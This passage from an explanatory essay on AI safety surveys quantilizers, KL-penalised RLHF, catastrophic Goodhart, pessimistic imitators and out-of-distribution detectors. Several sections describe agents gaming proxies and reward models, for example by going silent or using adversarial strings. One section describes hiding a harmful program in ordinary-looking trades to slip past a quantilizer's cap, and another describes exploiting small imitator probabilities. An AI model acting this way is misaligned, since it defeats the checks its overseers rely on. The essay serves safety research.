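| Turn it up full and close the vents | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Closing the vents keeps in the most heat, but it also traps any carbon monoxide. The maximiser closes them every time, and the quantilizers close them five or ten times as often as people do. With q at 1, a quantilizer imitates people. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose only the highest-ranked action that people ever take. It never takes an action that has zero probability under γ.

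### The guarantee

Write P(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. For every action,

P(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves this by cases. Actions above the cut-off have probability exactly γ(a)/q, actions below it have probability zero, and the action at the cut-off has a probability between the two.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does in some respect that U leaves out. As long as c(a) is never negative, we can multiply both sides by it and add up over all the actions:

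Σₐ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ γ(a) c(a).

So the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of acting as people do. If closing the vents does 100 units of harm and the other actions do none, then on average people cause 2 units and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes 20, which is the limit.

Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If a rule took some action more than 1/q times as often as γ does, a harm that comes from that action alone would break the guarantee. So any rule that keeps the guarantee for every possible harm must respect the cap on every action. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility possible within the cap, because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as they can take, then the next ones, until the probability runs out.

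The requirement that c is never negative matters more than it seems to. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so that the average is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might happen to keep only the harmful half and lose 1,000 each time. MIRI lists this as a known weakness of the proposal, since quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Carey proves that if the unmodelled part of the reward can be arbitrarily good or bad, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. Ordinary actions may well have large long-run effects in both directions, so this is a serious restriction for an AI with wide powers, though much less so for one with a narrow task such as sorting post.

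### Why this looks independent of the world model

The derivation holds for every non-negative harm function c, including one that nobody has written down and that the AI's world model cannot express. So the boiler AI's guarantee covers harm from carbon monoxide even before the AI knows the gas exists.

This kind of independence differs from verdict invariance. Once the AI learns about carbon monoxide, and its designers change U to match, closing the vents may drop to the bottom of the ranking, and the quantilizer will choose differently. The ranking depends on the world model, but the cap and the bound that follows from it do not.

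The same point came up in a forum debate about whether an AI that is uncertain about human values would escape Goodhart's law. One participant suggested building a system whose explicit goal is to stay in distribution, and said that quantilizing follows fairly directly from this. Another objected that far more possibilities lie outside the familiar region than inside it, so most of the top few per cent might still be unfamiliar. They added that if we ranked every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms by how good it is, most of the top 1 per cent would be nearly worthless.

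The first participant answered the objection about atoms by pointing out that a quantilizer samples from actions, plans or policies, not from arrangements of atoms. Random sampling would therefore look like a robot sending random commands to its motors, not one skilfully steering the planet into a random configuration. The size of the unfamiliar region is also not a problem if γ is well chosen, because the top 1 per cent is 1 per cent of γ's *probability*, however many strange actions exist.

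However, sampling from familiar actions keeps the world familiar only if the AI's own actions are the main thing that could make it unfamiliar, and the participant who gave this reply admitted that this assumption might not be reasonable. On a night when the flue is blocked, for example, people would hear the alarm and turn the boiler off. The bound still holds relative to the γ drawn from ordinary nights, but that γ no longer describes what people would do. The designers could let γ vary with the situation, but the AI would then need a description of the situation to know which γ applies, and that description comes from its world model.

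### Many small choices

The guarantee also weakens as the AI makes more choices. Suppose one reference action in a million is disastrous and q is 0.01. The risk per choice is then at most 1 in 10,000. If the AI makes 10,000 independent choices at that maximum risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. People who made the same number of choices would run a risk of about 1 per cent.

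That calculation assumes that each disaster comes from a single choice. Harm that comes from a *combination* of choices can grow much faster. Suppose an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and people in its position buy half the time and sell half the time. Another computer records a 1 for every purchase and a 0 for every sale, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. With q at one half, the AI may choose freely between buying and selling, since neither choice becomes more than twice as likely. It could therefore spell out any program, including the code of a dangerous AI, without making a single unusual trade.

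The remedy is to quantilize whole plans, so that the factor 1/q applies to the entire sequence. Limiting the overall factor to 100 by quantilizing each of 10,000 choices separately would require a q of about 0.9995. The AI could then rule out only the worst 0.05 per cent of actions at each step, which would hardly improve on imitation. But quantilizing whole plans still leaves the problem in the previous example: if 1 per cent of people's plans contain a disaster, a factor of 100 allows the AI's plan to be almost certain to contain one.

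So the protection depends on what counts as a single action, how long the AI runs and how safe people are to begin with. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, raises the questions of how to estimate the expected error and how to decide how much risk to accept. The formula doesn't show how to do either.

### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley and cross a finishing line, and the proxy was how far right the car was. In another, a robot had to hop forwards, and the proxy was how far the robot leaned. The third was a pinball game, where a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The reference distribution came from human demonstrations, with 901 runs for the car, 3,835 for the robot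 and 380 for pinball.

The agents trained only on the proxy exploited it. The car parked on the hill without finishing, the hopper leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents in all three tasks. With q = 0.01, quantilizing clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but it did somewhat worse in the other two. Pinball was the only task in which the theory offered a guarantee, so the results provide little evidence for or against it. The quantilizers also had to learn from a limited sample of demonstrations, which adds errors that the proof doesn't account for.

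In a comment thread on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one contributor said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. If q isn't too small, the AI can get round this by drawing 1,000 actions from γ, ranking them and choosing at random from the best ten. A simpler method, *best-of-n*, draws n actions and takes the best one. An action a can be chosen only if it is drawn at least once, and the chance of that is at most n times γ(a), so best-of-n obeys the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. If q is one in a billion, however, either method needs to draw billions of actions, and the designers would have to let the AI search for good actions directly.

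### The KL penalty in language models

Developers of language models use a relative of this idea when they train on human feedback. They start with a base model π₀, which has learned to predict text. They then fit a reward model to people's judgements of different answers, and train a new policy π to maximise

E[reward under π] − β D(π ‖ π₀),

where D is the KL divergence and β sets the price of departing from the base model. The main purpose of the penalty, according to Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), is to keep the policy close to the text on which the reward model was trained, where its errors should be small. A penalty of this kind can also follow from a worst-case rule.

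The best policy under this formula multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With β = 1, if one answer scores 3 points more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 20. The KL penalty therefore sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an answer can become, whereas the quantilizer limits the increase to a factor of 1/q. The penalty depends on the *average* logarithm of the increase across the answers the policy gives, so a policy can make a few answers far more likely with little penalty if it still gives them rarely.

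For example, suppose a policy raises the chance of a disastrous answer from one in a million to one in a hundred and otherwise copies the base model. Its divergence is only 0.082 nats. A quantilizer has a divergence of at most ln(1/q), so one limited to 0.082 nats would have q = 0.92. It could make the disaster at most 9 per cent more likely, whereas the other policy makes it 10,000 times more likely.

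In practice the penalty is also approximate, because developers commonly estimate the divergence from sampled answers and clip the extreme values. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) studies this approach. The reward model is imperfect too, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising too hard for an imperfect reward model eventually lowers performance under a better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this also happens with best-of-n, so a cap on every answer does not prevent it.

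### When the proxy makes rare, enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues asked when the KL penalty reliably keeps a policy useful. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on the tail of X, meaning how fast the probability of an error shrinks as errors get larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if this probability eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Wealth, unlike height, is heavy-tailed, since a few people are thousands of times richer than average.

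They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any score and any divergence above zero, some policy exceeds that score while staying within that divergence. The proof builds this policy by making scores above a very high threshold t slightly more common. For example, the base model's answers might have an error above t with probability 1/t³, and the new policy might raise this to 10/t while changing nothing else.

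| Threshold t | Chance under base model | Chance under new policy | Rise in average score | KL divergence | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 | 10 million times |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 | 10 trillion times |

As t rises, the policy keeps its gain of 15 points while its divergence shrinks towards zero. Replacing the 10 with a larger number gives a larger gain. But nearly all of the policy's answers are the same as before, so the average true value V hardly changes if V is light-tailed. The paper calls this *catastrophic Goodhart*. With light-tailed errors, the same construction requires a large divergence. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ, for example, the divergence would be about 10 nats however high the threshold.

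A quantilizer's cap rules out both policies in the table. With q = 0.01, the average error in this example can't exceed about 7, however the answers are ranked. But limiting error doesn't guarantee a gain in value. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random from answers scoring above a threshold, which is roughly what a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back down to the base model's. A very strict quantilizer could therefore be no more useful than imitation, even though its guarantee permits 1/q times as much harm.

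Thin tails help, but they aren't enough. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. The assumption of independence does a lot of work here. In one counterexample from the paper, true value follows a bell curve and the proxy errs only on middling answers, those with a true value between −1 and 1. A hard search for high scores then finds middling answers with big errors. Their average true value levels off at 1. (The paper gives 0, but among the middling answers the best need the smallest errors, so they come to dominate.)

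Evidence from 2024 about real reward models was mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues tested a small one and a medium-sized one on tens of thousands of sequences. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would fool the larger model. The best they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist, and ordinary training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback must succeed partly for reasons other than the KL penalty.

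Work in 2026 has looked for a better penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with *Rényi divergence*, which has an adjustable order α:

D_α(P ‖ Q) = ln( Σₛ Q(s) (P(s)/Q(s))^α ) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. Higher orders penalise large increases in probability more heavily, even on rare answers. In the table above, the order-2 divergence rises from 11.5 to 18.4 while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. As α goes to infinity, only the largest increase counts. Limiting the divergence to ln(1/q) then gives exactly the quantilizer's cap, so the KL penalty and the quantilizer are at opposite ends of the same scale.

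Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any order above 1, a fixed limit on the divergence also limits the reward a policy can gain. Their theorem covers many heavy tails, but not ones as heavy as the 1/t³ tail in the example. The quantilizer's cap works for those too, provided the average error is finite.

They also tried the idea on a small language model, using a weak reward model for training and a stronger one as a stand-in for true value. To make the training reward heavy-tailed, they raised it to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping its sign. Under the KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. At orders from 2 to 10, the stronger model's score was much steadier and usually levelled off. This fits the theory well, but they made the tails heavy on purpose, and they say that common reward models often look light-tailed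 on ordinary prompts.

A second experiment used a more natural source of extreme scores, an attack called TOMPA that searches directly for strings of tokens that a reward model overrates. These strings may be nonsense. The higher-order penalties again did better than KL. The attack also makes the 2024 result less reassuring, since a search that finds no extreme scores may have missed ones that a better search would find.

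### When the reference is itself a guess

All of these limits measure distance from a reference distribution. When the reference is human behaviour, obtaining it usually means training a model to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that behaviour close to the model's is not necessarily close to the people's.

The basic difficulty is that KL divergence does not behave like ordinary distance. If two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other, but two policies can each have a small divergence from a third while one has an infinite divergence from the other. Suppose a trusted person would never press a certain button, and a good imitator, unable to rule it out, gives it a chance of one in a million. The person is very close to the imitator, and a policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero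 divergence from it, yet that policy has an infinite divergence from the person. Similarly, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may press the button as often as once in 10,000 choices, so no multiple of the person's risk, which is zero, can bound the quantilizer's risk.

A one-in-a-million chance may seem tolerable. The paper's main theorem shows how a capable agent could use such chances to do almost anything. It assumes an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the person and favours those with short programs. The argument runs as follows:

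1. Take any hypothesis about how the person behaves, and any kind of event that has never yet happened.
2. Write a second hypothesis that agrees with the first until the event happens, and from then on pursues the agent's reward as effectively as possible.
3. The second program is longer, but only by the length needed to describe the event, the reward, a search procedure and a number that fixes how high to aim.
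4. All the data so far fits both hypotheses equally well, so the imitator must still give the second one some weight. If it is 100 bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times that of the first.
5. An agent can wait for the event and then act as the second hypothesis predicts. This costs at most about 69 nats, once, however long it goes on.

More data helps very little. As simple events occur in the data, the events that remain unprecedented take longer to describe, but the length of their descriptions grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The result counts especially against the hope that a target about behaviour can ignore the world model, because the proof uses only actions and observations, with no list of states to go out of date, and the constraint still loosens when something new happens.

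Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and that score was the agent's reward. For each 256-token conversation, the agent had a fixed budget of divergence from the base model, either 10 or 20 nats.

The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing, because the student then tends to say nothing back and an empty reply scores 0.5 out of 1. An agent with 20 nats used much of its budget at the start to establish this pattern. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. Agents with 10 nats did the same less reliably. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and the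 authors doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with nothing.

GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and chose the untrained base model over the 10-nat agents 85 per cent of the time, and over the 20-nat agents 89 per cent of the time. When the experimenters lengthened the conversations but kept the total divergence budget the same, empty replies stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. A small divergence per token is therefore not reassuring if the agent can diverge once and benefit for the rest of the conversation.

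This is good evidence that an agent can steer an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would not show. It doesn't test the whole theorem, because the language model is far from the ideal imitator in the proof and a silent teacher is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. The theorem also relies on reward-seeking being simple to describe, whereas silence is simple for other reasons, as the authors say.

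Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses put the chance of pressing the button at 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator puts it at 0. The probabilities of all the actions then usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. They describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

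If the set contains the true description of the person, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. So if a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is within a given limit, its divergence from the person is within that limit too. The quantilizer's cap also holds relative to the person, because 1/q times the imitator's probability is at most 1/q times the person's.

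The drawback is that the agent sometimes refuses to act. In the extreme case, the hypotheses disagree about everything and the agent can do nothing without help, although an earlier theorem shows that requests for help become rare over time. A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows a practical way to build such an agent. The authors suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a start, but they hesitate to rely on such a collection where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses about the person.

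## Recognising an unfamiliar situation

A familiar action can be dangerous in an unfamiliar situation, so an AI might also try to stay in distribution by checking the situation before it acts. It scores how unfamiliar the situation is and stops or asks for help if the score passes a threshold. Machine-learning researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. Robots in particular seem to need it because, as *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out, no training will cover every situation they may encounter.

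### How to score unfamiliarity

The main methods all start from a collection of familiar examples:

- *Likelihood*: train a model that gives every possible input a probability density, and flag inputs with a low density.
- *Reconstruction error*: train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. Flag inputs that it rebuilds badly.
- *Distance in features*: take a network that already does some task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Its inner layers turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called features. Flag inputs whose features are far from those of the familiar examples.
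- *Disagreement*: train several models on the same examples and flag inputs on which their answers differ. A cheaper relative uses one model and flags inputs for which even its favourite answer has a low probability.

These methods aren't specific to boilers or diamonds, but each one works on an input that somebody has already chosen how to represent. If the boiler AI's only sensor is a thermometer, a blocked flue changes none of the scores. Even when the sensors register a difference, whether it counts as strange can depend on how the AI records it.

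### The same pipe on three scales

A probability density is probability per unit of some scale, so it changes when the scale does. If f converts the old scale to the new one, the new density at f(x) is the old density at x divided by |f′(x)|.

Suppose a robot inspects pipes with radii r between 0 and 1 centimetre. Wide pipes are more common, and the probability density of r is 2r. The robot could record the radius, the cross-sectional area or the flow at a fixed pressure. As fractions of the widest pipe's values, the area is r² and the flow is r⁴ if it is smooth. Each of these numbers determines the other two, so the robot has the same information whichever it records.

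| What the robot records | Density | Narrow pipe, r = 0.1 | Wide pipe, r = 0.9 | The 5 per cent of pipes with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius, r | 2r | 0.2 | 1.8 | Radius below 0.22 |
| Cross-section, r² | 1 | 1 | 1 | No pipe stands out |
| Flow, r⁴ | 1/(2r²) | 50 | 0.62 | Radius above 0.97 |

A robot that flags the 5 per cent of pipes with the lowest probability density will flag narrow pipes if it records radius and wide pipes if it records flow.

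Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that density can fail to separate familiar inputs from strange ones with almost any data. Under mild conditions, you can re-express the inputs, changing only one coordinate, so that their densities match any positive score. If the inputs have two or more dimensions, you can even swap the densities of a familiar point and a strange one while leaving the distribution unchanged. These results assume a perfect model of the density, so more data would not help.

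People rarely re-express their inputs to fool a detector, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge. But the usual form of an input is also a choice, and it can be a bad one. In their example, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. To a person the white pixels stand out. But the white pixels share a tiny range of colours and the black ones a range a thousand times larger, so their densities are equal, and a density threshold flags only the grey. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but the densities are equal only if it is 1/1001.)

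The problem is more serious for an AI whose ontology changes, because such a change involves re-expressing the inputs. Even switching from radius to flow, a renaming and so the mildest kind of ontology shift, reverses the verdict.

Dividing one density by another solves this problem, because a change of scale affects both in the same way. (Renaming leaves KL divergence unchanged for the same reason.) The detector then compares the density of familiar inputs with the density that strange inputs would have. Somebody has to guess the second density, and which pipes the pipe robot flags depends on that guess. If the robot assumes that faulty pipes are equally likely to have any radius, the ratio is 2r on all three scales, and it flags narrow pipes. If it assumes that they are equally likely to have any flow, the ratio is 1/(2r²) on all three scales, and it flags wide ones.

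### House numbers that looked more likely than dogs

Researchers found problems with likelihood before they had these proofs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model on small photographs of subjects such as dogs, horses and trucks, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model gave the house numbers a higher density than new photographs of the familiar kind, when it should have given them a lower one. Encoding the familiar kind took 3.46 bits per colour value and encoding the house numbers took only 2.39, and fewer bits mean a higher density. With 3,072 colour values in each image, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

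The same error occurred in two other types of model, and in models trained on clothing and then tested on handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the dogs and trucks. For one restricted class of models, Nalisnick and colleagues explained the effect by the averages and spreads of the two sets of images. A bell curve is highest in the middle, so data bunched there will have a higher density than the more widely spread data used to fit the curve.

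In many dimensions, the densest point may look nothing like the data. If an image consisted of 3,072 independent numbers, each following a standard bell curve, nearly every image would lie about 55 units from the centre, yet the centre would have the highest density. One remedy is to flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. This *typicality test* could catch the house numbers, but it also depends on how you express the inputs. If the pipe robot records cross-sections, every pipe has the same density, so they all count as typical.

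### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Many detectors rely on a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into known categories. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such detectors can't reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs, because a network can learn to tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes either from everything else.

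A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks learned to tell them apart with 95 per cent accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, its features for them almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. A standard detection method based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

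Larger networks have richer features, but it is hard to know which ones to look at. When Li and colleagues used foreign images to choose the most revealing directions among the features, the distance method improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one foreign collection made the method worse at detecting others. So even if the network's features capture the relevant difference, the detector's designers may need to know in advance what kind of difference to look for.

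A classifier's confidence is no better a guide to whether an image is unfamiliar. The classifier can be unsure how to label an ordinary photograph containing several objects, and it may be confident about an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, the methods based on confidence also accepted more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar images.

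Detectors that rely on disagreement among models have a different weakness. As the models learn from a growing amount of familiar data, they tend to converge on the same answers, even for things none of them has seen. In one test by Li and colleagues, more training data made this kind of detector worse. The pessimistic imitator also relies on disagreement, but its hypotheses can include ones that fit every past observation and diverge later. A handful of networks trained in the same way may not include any that do this.

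Li and colleagues also show with a simple example that a better density model can be a worse detector. Familiar readings follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign readings follow one around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect model of the familiar readings is centred on 0, so it rates readings as stranger the further they are from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A bad model, centred far below 0, rates readings as stranger the higher they are, and its AUROC is 0.92. It does better only because the foreign readings happen to be high. If they were centred on −2, the bad model's AUROC would be 0.08 and the perfect model's would still be 0.86.

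You could instead give the classifier an extra category for "anything else" and train it on examples of that category. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra category. The network recognised that bottles and cans were neither keyboards nor porcupines, but it often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

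Some of the poor results in this field come from flawed tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark had counted a category from the training data as foreign. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. But the paper also found that detectors do worse than they could if they had seen the foreign data, a gap like the one Li and colleagues describe.

Detection works much better on some subjects than on others. On standard image tests, detectors commonly score above 0.85. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, and none averaged more than 0.55. Language models are trained on so much of the web that, according to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text has become blurry. *AP-OOD* (2026) adds that developers train these models in several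 phases on different data, so it isn't clear which distribution to measure from. It also warns that a detector that succeeds on a few test sets may not work in general, since most of the unfamiliar inputs a system could plausibly meet remain untested.

### The factory robot

The forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* proposes using such a detector. In its example, a robot works in a factory, and an autoencoder has learned to compress views of the factory floor. The robot drops a part, chases it and opens the emergency exit. The autoencoder can't accurately reconstruct the daylight, sky and buildings outside, so its reconstruction error jumps and a simpler controller stops the robot. The proposer thought this would fix many alignment problems.

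The AI researcher Abram Demski replied with a different case. Suppose the factory installs a new machine that runs on AI. The robot has never worked alongside another AI, and doing so might well expose a flaw in the goals it has learned. But the new machine may look much like the old ones, so the autoencoder compresses it easily and no alarm sounds.

His objection applies beyond this one machine. The danger with a capable AI is that its abilities carry over to new situations while its good behaviour does not. If those abilities include compressing images, the detector will accept the situations we wanted it to catch. Demski argued that making the code so short that the training examples cover every possible code would not reliably prevent this, because an unfamiliar thing can still get the code of a familiar one. A tiny change to an image can make a network mistake it for something else,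 and the robot could likewise give the new machine the code for "conveyor belt".

The proposer then suggested that the robot continually predict its next sensor readings, while a separate program compares those predictions with what happens. The robot would shut down if the errors added up to much more than they did in simulation. This is an improvement, because the check would catch a machine that looks like a conveyor belt but behaves oddly. But prediction error is an imperfect sign of danger. A harmless flickering lamp could trigger a shutdown, and the check would miss a new machine that behaves predictably until the robot asks it for a favour.

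### Unfamiliar in the ways that matter

A more extreme case, involving a diamond and a hospital patient, comes from a debate about *automated ontology identification*, the hope that a procedure could learn from a limited set of labelled examples how to answer human questions using an AI's own model of the world. Suppose an AI has learned to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" It should still answer yes if the diamond sits at an angle that appears in none of the examples, and probably also if something has turned the diamond into its mirror image.

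Suppose the question is "Is the patient healthy?" and the AI is planning surgery. Moving the patient slightly to the left makes no difference, as with the diamond. But turning the patient into a mirror image would be fatal, because a mirror-image body could not digest any food on Earth. The geometrical change is the same for the diamond and the patient. One participant concluded that the property we want is "out of distribution with respect to our values".

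That participant also considered treating mirror images as unfamiliar in both cases, which would not harm the diamond. But it is hard to see how the AI would learn this rule from its examples. The AI could instead reject all very sophisticated plans, but then less cautious systems would outperform it.

I don't see how a more accurate detector would solve the problem in this example. Even with a perfect detector of geometrical change, someone would still have to specify which of these changes matters.

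### Watching for features that come apart

Stuart Armstrong's work on model splintering suggests a more selective alarm. The AI watches for features that used to occur together and no longer do, rather than for anything new. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of an AI that is rewarded for images of happy people. In its training images, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad", so the reward could depend on the faces or on the words. Then the AI becomes able to change the text, and it can produce unsmiling people labelled "happy". On Armstrong's approach, it should notice that the faces and words no longer match and generate two candidate rewards, one based on faces and one on words. He uses the term *concept extrapolation* for extending an old concept to situations where its usual features no longer occur together.

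The AI can notice from unlabelled images that a pattern in its training data no longer holds. Armstrong's simplest case uses images of two handwritten digits, one above the other. Two zeros have the label "zero" and two ones have the label "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also be a feature, so there are hundreds of ways to extend the labelling rule to new images. If the AI then sees many images with a zero above a one, it should distinguish top from bottom, but if it sees digits with mismatched left and right halves, it should distinguish left from right.

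This could help the factory robot. If no machine it has encountered has reacted to what it does, "is a machine" and "doesn't react to me" have always occurred together, and a machine that reacts would separate them. But features that used to occur together often separate for reasons that don't matter, such as the morning shift getting new overalls. Armstrong says that settling on two candidates instead of hundreds in the happy-face example is a human judgement about which features are important. He believes that an AI with a good world model could find "real people being happy" among the most likely interpretations of its examples, but says he has not proved it. He can easily construct cases in his own mathematical framework where extrapolation fails because there are too many options and a wrong choice does too much harm.

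The AI also has to represent both features before it can notice them separating. A simple video game shows how easily it may not.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

In the game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When the experimenters move the coin, the agent jumps over it and keeps going to the right-hand wall. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the training rewards don't determine which goal is right, so the goal the agent learns depends on which one the learning method favours. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports solving the problem with a concept-extrapolation method.

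Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, argues instead that unfamiliar situations are inevitable and that an agent should recognise them, act cautiously and ask for help. For example, a coffee-making robot trained on clear worktops might find a vase in its way. The robot can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, so it needs to ask someone.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen, Plaut and colleagues tested this in CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the far right, and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. The agent then played levels with randomly placed coins and could ask the expert what to do at any step. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. The team ran each version on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked equally often.

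Five of the methods asked for help when the agent seemed unsure which action to take, and all five beat playing without help. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Two other methods applied an anomaly detector to either the screen or the agent's internal features, and did better. However, asking at random moments clearly beat the five uncertainty-based methods and did about as well as the anomaly detectors.

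To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further systems on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. Both did far better than any of the other methods, so those methods had plenty of room for improvement. The system given the screen image asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4 per cent when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was, probably because the agent's features didn't represent the coin at all, since the agent could succeed during training by running right.

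This is only one game and one training method, and a richer agent might well represent the coin. But it clearly shows a detector failing because the agent's representation leaves out what has changed. Plaut's group later found that sophisticated detectors did worse than the simple rule of asking for help if the level had already taken a long time.

### What the guarantees assume

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor for help. They first prove that this can fail if the agent asks about a shrinking share of situations. Suppose the possible situations are divided into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one region doesn't help in the others. The agent will then have to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but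 in the worst case these risks accumulate until a catastrophe is almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

To do better, they assume *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If s is the current situation and s′ is one that the mentor has already advised on, then using the old advice changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

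L × (distance between s and s′),

where L is a constant. With L = 0.01 and a distance of 0.5, for example, old advice adds at most half a percentage point of risk. The agent normally follows a standard learning algorithm. But if it has no sufficiently similar case in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take, it asks. Provided the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

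*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The bound on the share of steps that need help depends heavily on how many dimensions describe a situation. With n dimensions, it shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. For a million steps, ignoring constants, it is about 3 per cent with one dimension and 53 per cent with ten.

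The guarantee also depends on what counts as similar. In the paper's example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer, so advice about one is useful for the other. But if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a description that treats size as a simple length violates the assumption. The paper's response is that a more careful description would place the two spots far apart. That is true, but whoever writes that description must already know the size at which the risk jumps. The paper adds that the agent needs only a way to measure how close a situation is to past ones, not the full description. This makes the agent easier to build, but the theorem still relies on the sort of detector that did badly in CoinRun.

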